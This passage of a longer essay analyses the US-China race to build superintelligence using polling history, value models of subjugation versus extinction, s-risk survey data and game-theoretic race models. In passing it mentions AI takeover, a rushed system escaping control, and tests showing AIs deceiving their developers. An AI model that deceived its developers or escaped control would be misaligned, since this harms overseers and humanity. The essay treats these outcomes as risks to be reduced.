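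In West Germany, pollsters asked much the same question for over 25 years. They asked whether it was more important to defend democracy, even if this involved a nuclear war, or to avoid war, even if this meant living under a communist government. Rattinger, in *The Federal Republic of Germany*, gives the results:

| Date | Defend democracy | Avoid war | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1955 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
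| July 1960 | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| March 1976 | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| February 1979 | 23% | 52% | 25% |
| July 1981 | 30% | 45% | 25% |

West German opinion was almost evenly divided in the 1950s. By the late 1970s, about two-thirds of those who gave an answer preferred to avoid war. West Germans had an unusually clear view of both outcomes, because their country would have been a main battlefield and millions of Germans already lived under communism in East Germany.

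During a crisis over Berlin, Britain's Gallup poll asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" Time reported that 31% chose to be Red, 21% preferred nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Only 3% thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war, so most of those who chose war presumably expected it to kill them.

These answers depended heavily on the wording. Rattinger reports that in a February 1982 survey, only 5% of West Germans said they would accept living in a socialist country to preserve peace, and another 15% said "maybe". Seven months earlier, 45% had preferred a communist government to war. The main difference is probably that the earlier question mentioned nuclear war and the later one didn't. In surveys from 1977 to 1980, about three-quarters of those who answered wanted West Germany to defend itself against an attack, but only about a fifth did if this meant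 using nuclear weapons on German soil. Rattinger suspects that many people had no settled opinion and reacted to whichever unpleasant detail the pollster mentioned.

None of these questions was about extinction. People who would rather live under communism than fight a nuclear war would presumably also prefer it to everyone's death, whereas those who chose war might have expected humanity to survive. The polls therefore probably understate how many people would have preferred subjugation to extinction. They also show that a sizeable minority was willing to accept enormous destruction to avoid foreign rule, and that minority could include the people in government.

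### The same reasoning applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang made this connection in 2025. They warn, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the thinking behind "better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. If several powers did the same, they write, the result would be "global Russian roulette". For example, if America and China each took an independent 10% risk of a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%.

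The reasoning is weaker for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Hook wanted the West to be willing to fight because deterrence, if it worked, would prevent both war and surrender. But a government that builds a superintelligence to avoid foreign rule must risk losing control of it in order to succeed, even if its rival never attacks.

A state could still threaten to build a superintelligence to persuade its rival to agree that neither would build one. This would be more like nuclear deterrence, but it would stop being safe once the state had built most of the system to make the threat believable.

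Humanity could also lose control to AI without going extinct. Greenblatt roughly estimates that, on average, about half of humanity would survive an AI takeover. The survivors might live under AI rulers they could neither influence nor leave. Rule by a foreign government could be better or worse than that, depending on the AI's goals for people and what the government did.

### How long subjugation lasts and how bad it is

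Subjugation has two obvious advantages over extinction. People who would have died get to live, and their descendants might one day be free. How much these advantages are worth depends on how good life would be under the regime and how long the regime would last.

Suppose a year of life in freedom is worth 1 and a year of life under the regime is worth *w*. If *w* is positive, life under the regime is still worth living, and if it is negative, life there is worse than not existing. Let *T* be the number of years of human history that someone cares about, and *D* the number of those years that the regime lasts. If the population stays constant and people are free after the regime falls, the value of subjugation per person alive at any one time is:

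*wD* + (*T* − *D*)

Extinction is worth zero. If *T* is 1,000 years, uninterrupted freedom is worth 1,000, and the results for two different regimes are:

| Life under the regime | It lasts 100 years | It lasts 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Poor but worth living (*w* = 0.4) | 940 | 400 |
| Worse than not existing (*w* = −0.5) | 850 | −500 |

If life under the regime is worth living, subjugation is better than extinction however long it lasts, even if lock-in destroys most of the future's value. If life under the regime is worse than not existing, the comparison depends on how long the regime lasts. With *w* at −0.5, extinction would be preferable only if the regime lasted for more than two-thirds of the period. With *w* at −9, it would be preferable if the regime lasted for more than a tenth.

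Many writers on the long-term future call both extinction and a permanent global dictatorship "existential catastrophes", because both would destroy most of humanity's potential. The shared label can be misleading, because one may be much worse than the other. For example, a permanent but tolerable dictatorship might lose 60% of the value of a free future, while extinction would lose all of it.

The ranking also depends on how much weight someone gives to future people. Someone who cares only about people alive today, and expects them to live another 50 years on average, would value the tolerable regime at 20 and the terrible one at −25, whether the regime lasts for a century or forever. If the terrible regime would last a century, this person would prefer extinction, while someone who cared equally about future generations would prefer survival by a wide margin. Caring about future people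 is therefore a strong reason to choose survival if the regime will eventually fall, but it also makes a terrible regime that never falls much worse.

A third view combines parts of the other two by counting the unhappy lives of future people but not the happy ones. This fits the common belief that it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to suffer terribly, but that nobody has a duty to create a happy child. On this view, any lasting regime looks worse than extinction, because some of its subjects would be miserable even if most lived well. But free societies also contain miserable people, so the same reasoning would favour extinction over freedom, and most people would take that as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

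Small differences in an AI-backed regime's annual chance of falling would greatly change how long it lasts. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year will last 100 years on average and is almost certain to be gone within 1,000. If a superintelligence reduces the chance to 0.01%, the regime has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. An obedient superintelligence might prevent mutinies and revolutions, but disputes over succession could still bring a regime down. Its fall might also not bring freedom, since another dictator or an escaped AI could take its place.

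There is better evidence that *w* can be positive. In a 2023 Ipsos survey of happiness, China had the highest score of any country, although it was only in the middle of the World Happiness Report's ranking. People in a dictatorship may be afraid to complain, and prisoners in Xinjiang did not take part. Even so, it would be strange to claim that most people in China today would be better off if they had never been born. They have jobs, families and friends, and many have become much richer during their lifetimes.

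If most people under a regime with a superintelligence lived roughly as people in China live today, subjugation would be bad but clearly better than extinction. The regime might treat its subjects better or worse than that. It could afford to make them all rich, but it would not need their work and could stop caring about their welfare. Foreigners might also fare worse than the Chinese do now.

### Rule that includes deliberate suffering

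The strongest case for preferring extinction involves rulers who want some people to suffer. Few dictators have tortured people on a large scale just to make them suffer, but a superintelligence could let a ruler keep victims alive indefinitely. Some people who study AI worry more about this than about extinction. They call it an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on an enormous scale. In one forum discussion about the race with China, a participant called s-risks "massively worse" than extinction. The participant suggested that s-risks influence even people who think them unlikely and claim to care only about stopping everyone from building a superintelligence.

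David Althaus's survey gives some idea of how common such wishes are. It found somewhat more support for extreme eternal punishment in China than in America. The survey included statements like "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it". To count as consistent supporters, people had to agree with a statement of this kind, choose "forever" from 11 possible lengths of punishment, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it.

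The researchers excluded inattentive and dishonest participants, as well as people who gave impossible birth years or percentages that didn't add up. This changed some of the results a great deal. A reader found that in the unfiltered data, a quarter of Chinese participants seemed to think at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. In the filtered data, a quarter put the figure at 10% or more.

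The reader thought this large drop showed that Chinese participants had been more careless than British or American ones, and that their answers were probably still less reliable after filtering. One of the researchers replied that people answering at random would rarely count as consistent supporters, and that the proportion who did barely changed when the team included everyone. This is a good answer to the worry about random clicking, because somebody choosing at random would pick "forever" only about 9% of the time and would also have to meet the other conditions. It is less convincing about people who agree with everything or always pick the last option, because they could meet all the conditions without reading the questions.

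Even if the results are right, the difference between the countries is fairly small. The more worrying result is that between 10% and 20% of people in both countries seem to support extreme, endless punishment. Many of them might relent if they had to watch someone suffer, which is much harder than agreeing with a survey statement. But if a ruler with absolute power shared their view and thought that 10% of humanity deserved this punishment, about 820 million people would be in danger.

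Even if the other 90% lived well, adding up everyone's welfare would make such a world worse than extinction if one person's torment is more than nine times as bad as another person's good life is good. Most people would probably say that unbearable pain is well above that threshold. Others reject this kind of adding up, either because they think no amount of happiness can make up for torture or because they think it would be wrong to let billions of contented people die to spare the victims. The likelihood of such a regime matters as much as its badness, and nothing in the Chinese government's recent conduct suggests that it wants to torment a large part of humanity forever.

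### Why people want America to stay ahead

Surveys that ask people to rank the possible outcomes of AI are hard to find. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, ran a series of Twitter polls in 2023 that came fairly close. He asked whether people would rather have advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. A majority preferred the delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not typical of the public, and many of them distrust any central power. The polls show that these people feared a monopoly on AI, but a ten-year delay is much less bad than extinction, so the results are not evidence that they would risk death to avoid a monopoly.

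The forum discussion mentioned above gives more direct evidence about priorities. It began when someone asked why a Chinese victory would increase the risk of extinction at all. Several participants answered that extinction risk was not their only reason for wanting America to win, or not even their main one. One attributed about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of AI takeover, and three-fifths to a worse future if no misaligned AI took over. He noted that part of the higher risk came from the close race that a Chinese victory would probably involve, not from China itself. Another participant cared somewhat more about giving America time to work on safety than about the difference between American and Chinese rule, but said he might change his mind within six months.

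Other reasons for preferring an American lead had little to do with either country's values. American safety advocates have more influence over American companies than over Chinese ones, so the further ahead those companies are, the more time a pause would gain. China might also take American warnings about AI more seriously if America were ahead, because a country that is behind has an obvious motive to ask its rival to stop. Another suggestion was that if a country is going to end the world, some people would prefer it to be their own.

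One participant had noticed that the same people would sometimes tell him the main problem with China was the risk of AI takeover, and at other times that it was the Chinese government's values. He suspected that they chose whichever reason their listener would find most convincing.

In the earlier formula for the advantage of America building a superintelligence, (1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) + (*q* − *p*)(*C* − *D*), a higher risk of China losing control (*q* above *p*) counts against China only if Chinese control (*C*) is better than no control (*D*). Someone who sincerely believes "better dead than Red" ranks *D* above *C*, and so should count that risk in China's favour.

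The participant who divided the harm into two-fifths and three-fifths must therefore think Chinese control is better than an AI takeover. Suppose that American control is worth 1, Chinese control 0.8 and no control 0, and that America has a 30% chance of losing control. The first term, the loss from having Chinese rather than American control, is then 0.14. For the second term, the loss from China's greater chance of losing control, to be two-thirds as large, China's chance would have to be about 12 percentage points higher than America's. If Chinese control were worth only 0.5, the gap would have to be about 47 points. So the worse someone thinks Chinese rule would be, the harder it is to claim that takeover risk is a large part of their objection to it.

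## How much risk of disaster a preference between outcomes can justify

Someone who would rather live under a rival government than see humanity die out should still accept some risk of disaster to avoid that government's rule. We can calculate how much by scoring control by one's own state as 1, a disaster in which nobody controls the superintelligence as 0, and control by the rival as 1 − *e*, where *e* is the person's *enmity* toward the rival. Enmity is 0 for someone who doesn't mind which state wins and 1 for someone who thinks the rival's success would be as bad as disaster. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities.

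### The break-even risk

Suppose America is certain to win if it races, but the rush gives it a risk *r* of disaster. If it yields, China builds a superintelligence at its own pace, with a risk *r*′. Racing is worth 1 − *r* to an American, and yielding is worth (1 − *r*′)(1 − *e*). Racing is therefore better only if:

*r* < *r*′ + *e* − *r*′*e*

If *r*′ is 10%, the limit is 10% for someone with no enmity, 28% at *e* = 0.2 and 55% at *e* = 0.5. The extra risk worth taking, above the 10% that America would face anyway, is *e* multiplied by the chance that China would keep control.

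No country can be certain of winning, though. Suppose America has an even chance, and the risk of disaster in a race is *r* whoever wins. Racing is then worth only (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2), because half of the races that avoid disaster end in Chinese control. With *r*′ still at 10%, these are the highest risks at which racing is better than yielding:

| Enmity | America is certain to win | America has an even chance |
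|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government had an enmity of 1 and accepted a 10% risk of losing control to avoid a 20% chance of a Chinese superintelligence. With a lower enmity, not building could be the better choice. If China also had a 10% risk of losing control of any superintelligence it built, and a world without superintelligence was worth as much as American control, building would be better only if *e* was above about 0.44.

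Both countries could also hold back. The value of a world without superintelligence might be a little below 1, since a superintelligence under American control could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for most diseases. If that value is 0.95, a race that America was certain to win would be better than mutual restraint only if the risk of disaster was below 5%, however much Americans feared Chinese rule. If America might lose, enmity becomes a reason not to race. With even odds and an enmity of 0.2, a race would be worth only 0.9 even with no risk of disaster.

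China might agree to hold back and then build in secret. Suppose China would win if it did this, with a 10% risk of disaster, and that America's alternative is an even race with a 20% risk. At an enmity of 0.5, America should prefer the agreement if it has more than a 30% chance of holding. If America were certain to win the race, the agreement would need more than a 70% chance. A country confident of winning therefore needs to be surer that its rival will comply, which may be why people who expect America to win often dismiss treaties.

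niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, made a more elaborate calculation of this kind. niplav estimated how soon each country would build transformative AI, how likely extinction would be and how good each country's success would be, and then ran a simulation that allowed for uncertainty about all of these. Extinction scored 0, and AI built by an international consortium under no time pressure scored 1. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than leaving the field to China. Campaigning for the consortium was better than racing, however, if the campaign had at least a 20% chance of success. Other people would put in different guesses, but the result shows that racing can be better than giving up and still be worse than a fairly unlikely agreement.

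### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

Countries in a race also choose how careful to be, and each one's choice affects the other's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this, from which the scores of 1, 0 and 1 − *e* come. It has four rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
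2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

If *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. This is less strange than it sounds, because a laboratory can know how many chips and researchers it has without knowing how hard the problem is. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. In equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its own level:

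1. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning is worth *s* to the team, and letting another team win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
3. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases happen 1/*n* of the time, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*.
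4. The gain equals the cost when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ*/(*en*) is more than 1, teams choose complete safety.

The risk of disaster is then 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if teams choose complete safety. The table gives the risk for two teams with *μ* = 1, along with the results when teams know more:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
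| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When two teams know nothing, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the danger, but with five teams the risk at an enmity of 0.5 is 60%.

The race is more dangerous when teams know their own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking fewer precautions. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, and it would rarely have won by being careful. Stronger teams expect this, so they reduce their own precautions to stay ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and one with a capability of 0.9 chooses only 0.6.

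If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the weaker team must choose a level just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to *Δ*/*e* before the weaker team finds it worthwhile to overtake. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 or more can be completely safe, which happens in a quarter of races. A leader with a lead of only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. At this enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because a leader that is far ahead knows it has time to be careful. It is still more dangerous than ignorance because, when the teams are close, the leader knows it must take more risk to win.

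In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins, which exaggerates the importance of tiny leads. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck and found that races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Armstrong and colleagues had found that when enmity is high, public knowledge can be more dangerous than private knowledge. In a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this holds only if a small lead makes victory nearly certain. Higher enmity made the race riskier whatever the teams knew, so that conclusion is more robust than the ones about information.

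Armstrong and colleagues do not consider enmities above 1, which would mean that a team preferred disaster to a rival's success, as anyone who means "better dead than Red" literally does. With an enmity of 1.2 and *r*′ at 10%, the break-even formula gives a limit of 118%, so the team would prefer racing to yielding even if racing was certain to end in disaster.

### Laggards and half-finished safety research

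Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled a race in which two countries gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, each country decides whether to use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely in this model either, but a close race is not always more dangerous than one in which the countries are far apart.

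They compare the countries to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can hope to win without cheating, and runners who are hopelessly behind give up. The runner most tempted to cheat is one who is behind but could win by cutting a corner. Similarly, if enmity is high and the country behind has a reasonable chance of winning with its less advanced technology, the overall risk falls as it catches up. If enmity is moderate or the country behind is too weak to win by gambling, the risk rises as it catches up.

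This complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. A lead gives American laboratories time to be careful, but it could also make Chinese laboratories more reckless. Whether a seven-month gap would do so depends on how much a slightly less capable AI could achieve, which nobody knows.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire, because making a technology safer may lead countries to use it sooner. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and one country is ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time someone uses it, both countries use it immediately. If the chance is above about 20%, neither country uses any version until the laggard catches up or one of them masters the technology. Research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely.

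This is a reason to be cautious about giving a rival a partly working alignment method. A large enough improvement still makes everyone safer. A small one can too if enmity is high, because countries desperate to win would have used the dangerous version anyway.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people think America and China cannot stop racing because they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

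In their model, each of two countries either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risks. The first to get AGI receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country imposes a cost *c* on both, representing the danger of catastrophe. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

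(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If *A* is 1, *B* is 0.5 and *x* is 30%, the gain is 0.1. If *c* is less than the gain, each country will accelerate whatever it expects the other to do. If *c* is more than the gain, each would rather keep to the normal pace if the other does, but would accelerate if it expected the other to. In this model, once one country accelerates, the other adds no further danger by joining in.

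Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is this second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. A country in either game ranks the four possible outcomes as follows:

| Rank | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races alone | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | It races alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It holds back alone | It holds back alone |

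The games differ only in the order of the top two outcomes, but that order changes what a treaty needs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by breaking its promise, so a treaty needs penalties. In a trust dilemma, neither country wants to cheat if the other is keeping its word, so a treaty mainly needs a way to check that both are. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a credible promise to hold back if the other side also holds back could be enough to start with.

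The right order depends on whether a country would rather race alone or have nobody build a superintelligence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a simple way to decide. If, relative to nobody building one, disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, then racing alone is the worse option when the risk of disaster is above 10%. If disaster would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because a country that races alone cannot lose to a rival.

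The essay is a good reply to a critic of AI safety, quoted in it, who claims that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That threshold would be right only if disaster were no worse than winning is good. Fear of Chinese rule is a reason to race if China is racing, but when the chance of doom is above the threshold, it is not a reason to break an agreement that China is keeping.

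Leaders might not think disaster is so much worse than winning is good, though. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that building a superintelligence quickly could let people live almost indefinitely who would otherwise die of old age. That might matter a good deal to leaders in their seventies and eighties. If leaders also thought that the risk of disaster was very low and that losing would not be so bad, both sides might prefer a race to mutual restraint, and there would be no dilemma.

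Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. They assume a 15% risk of disaster if a racing country wins, a rough figure based on surveys of researchers. Their scale is different, but if *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the cost of disaster, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). For two equally capable countries and a moderate level of uncertainty, their formulas then imply that:

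- If enmity is above about 0.57, both countries race.
- If it is between about 0.32 and 0.57, each holds back only if it trusts the other to do so.
- If it is below about 0.32, each holds back even if the other races.

When one country is ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In this model, a country that pauses can still win later with a safe system, so the results are more encouraging for a temporary pause than for a permanent ban.

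In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, Root (2026) also concludes that accumulating dangers such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

Real countries make these choices repeatedly, which gives them a chance to punish cheating. Abraham and colleagues show that even in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries can keep to the normal pace if each threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and slower development is profitable in the meantime. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats has less punishment to fear, so an agreement that has lasted for years could collapse when it matters most.

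### What a decision to race reveals

If a government races, its enemies may conclude that it would rather destroy the world than lose. The break-even formula supports a much weaker conclusion. For a government that is confident of winning and sees yielding as the only alternative, racing makes sense if:

*e* > (*r* − *r*′)/(1 − *r*′)

where *r* and *r*′ are the risks as the government sees them. Suppose one government thinks racing carries a 40% risk of disaster and yielding a 10% risk. It should race only if its enmity is above about 0.33. Another government thinks the risks are 2% and 1%, so an enmity just above 0.01 is enough. Both governments might build the same data centres and make the same speeches about victory. A government that thought its rival was the more careless of the two could race with no enmity at all.

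The Manhattan Project shows that people's willingness to take a risk can be a misleading guide to which outcome they prefer. In 1942, as Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. The project continued, partly because the Americans feared that Germany was building a bomb and partly because the physicists had calculated that the danger was remote. Arthur Compton, one of the senior physicists, thought the end of the world would be worse than a Nazi victory. In a remark quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he said it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million.

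Governments may likewise be racing today because they think the danger is small. Rendall and colleagues warn that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate the risk of rogue AI. Low perceived risk fits the American government's behaviour better than extreme enmity does. Trump has played down the need to slow AI development, and his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on selling chips to China, which a government terrified of Chinese victory would be unlikely to do. But this inference relies on the government's statements and chip policy, as well as on the fact that it is racing.

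A government's decision to race may also be weak evidence of what it thinks is in the national interest. Roussel and colleagues note that the United States holds a presidential election every four years, which can make politicians favor short-term policies even if those policies harm the country later. A president could support a race because it pleases donors or creates construction jobs, without having weighed disaster against Chinese rule.

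A serious accident would help to distinguish enmity from complacency. If a government slowed down after an AI escaped and did great damage, it had probably underestimated the risk. If it admitted that the risk was high and carried on, enmity would be a better explanation, although the government might also believe that its rival would never stop. Before such an accident, test results showing that AIs deceive their developers might change the mind of a government that thinks the risk is low, but a government that already accepts that the risk is high needs reassurance about what its rival would do if it won.

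The two countries may also disagree about which game they are in. Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and rewards, but acknowledge that the countries might choose differently if they did not. If American leaders saw a 20% risk of disaster and Chinese leaders saw a 1% risk, America might be in a trust dilemma and China in a prisoner's dilemma. America would then be right to expect China to cheat, even though America did not want to cheat itself.

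### What changes if the rival would spare people

Evidence that China would not kill on a large scale reduces enmity, because it makes Chinese control less frightening. Suppose an American values life under Chinese control at 0.6 if there is no extermination and at 0 if there is. Their enmity is 0.58 if they think extermination is 30% likely, and about 0.41 if they think it is 1% likely. With *r*′ at 10% and America certain to win, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 62% to 47%. It remains high because this person also strongly dislikes subjugation, which can happen without mass killing.

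The risk of misalignment does not depend on Chinese leaders' intentions. If a rushed American system has a 50% chance of escaping, learning that those leaders are merciful does not change that chance, but it does change what America should do, because 50% is below the first limit and above the second. A Chinese system would also be no less likely to escape if its builders meant well.

Lower enmity can still make disaster less likely indirectly, by giving countries less reason to skimp on safety. Chinese leaders' enmity matters too, and it depends on what they expect America to do with a superintelligence. If they believe an American victory would end the Communist Party's rule, as Amodei's later essay suggests it might, they have reason to accept much more risk than if they expect America to leave them alone.
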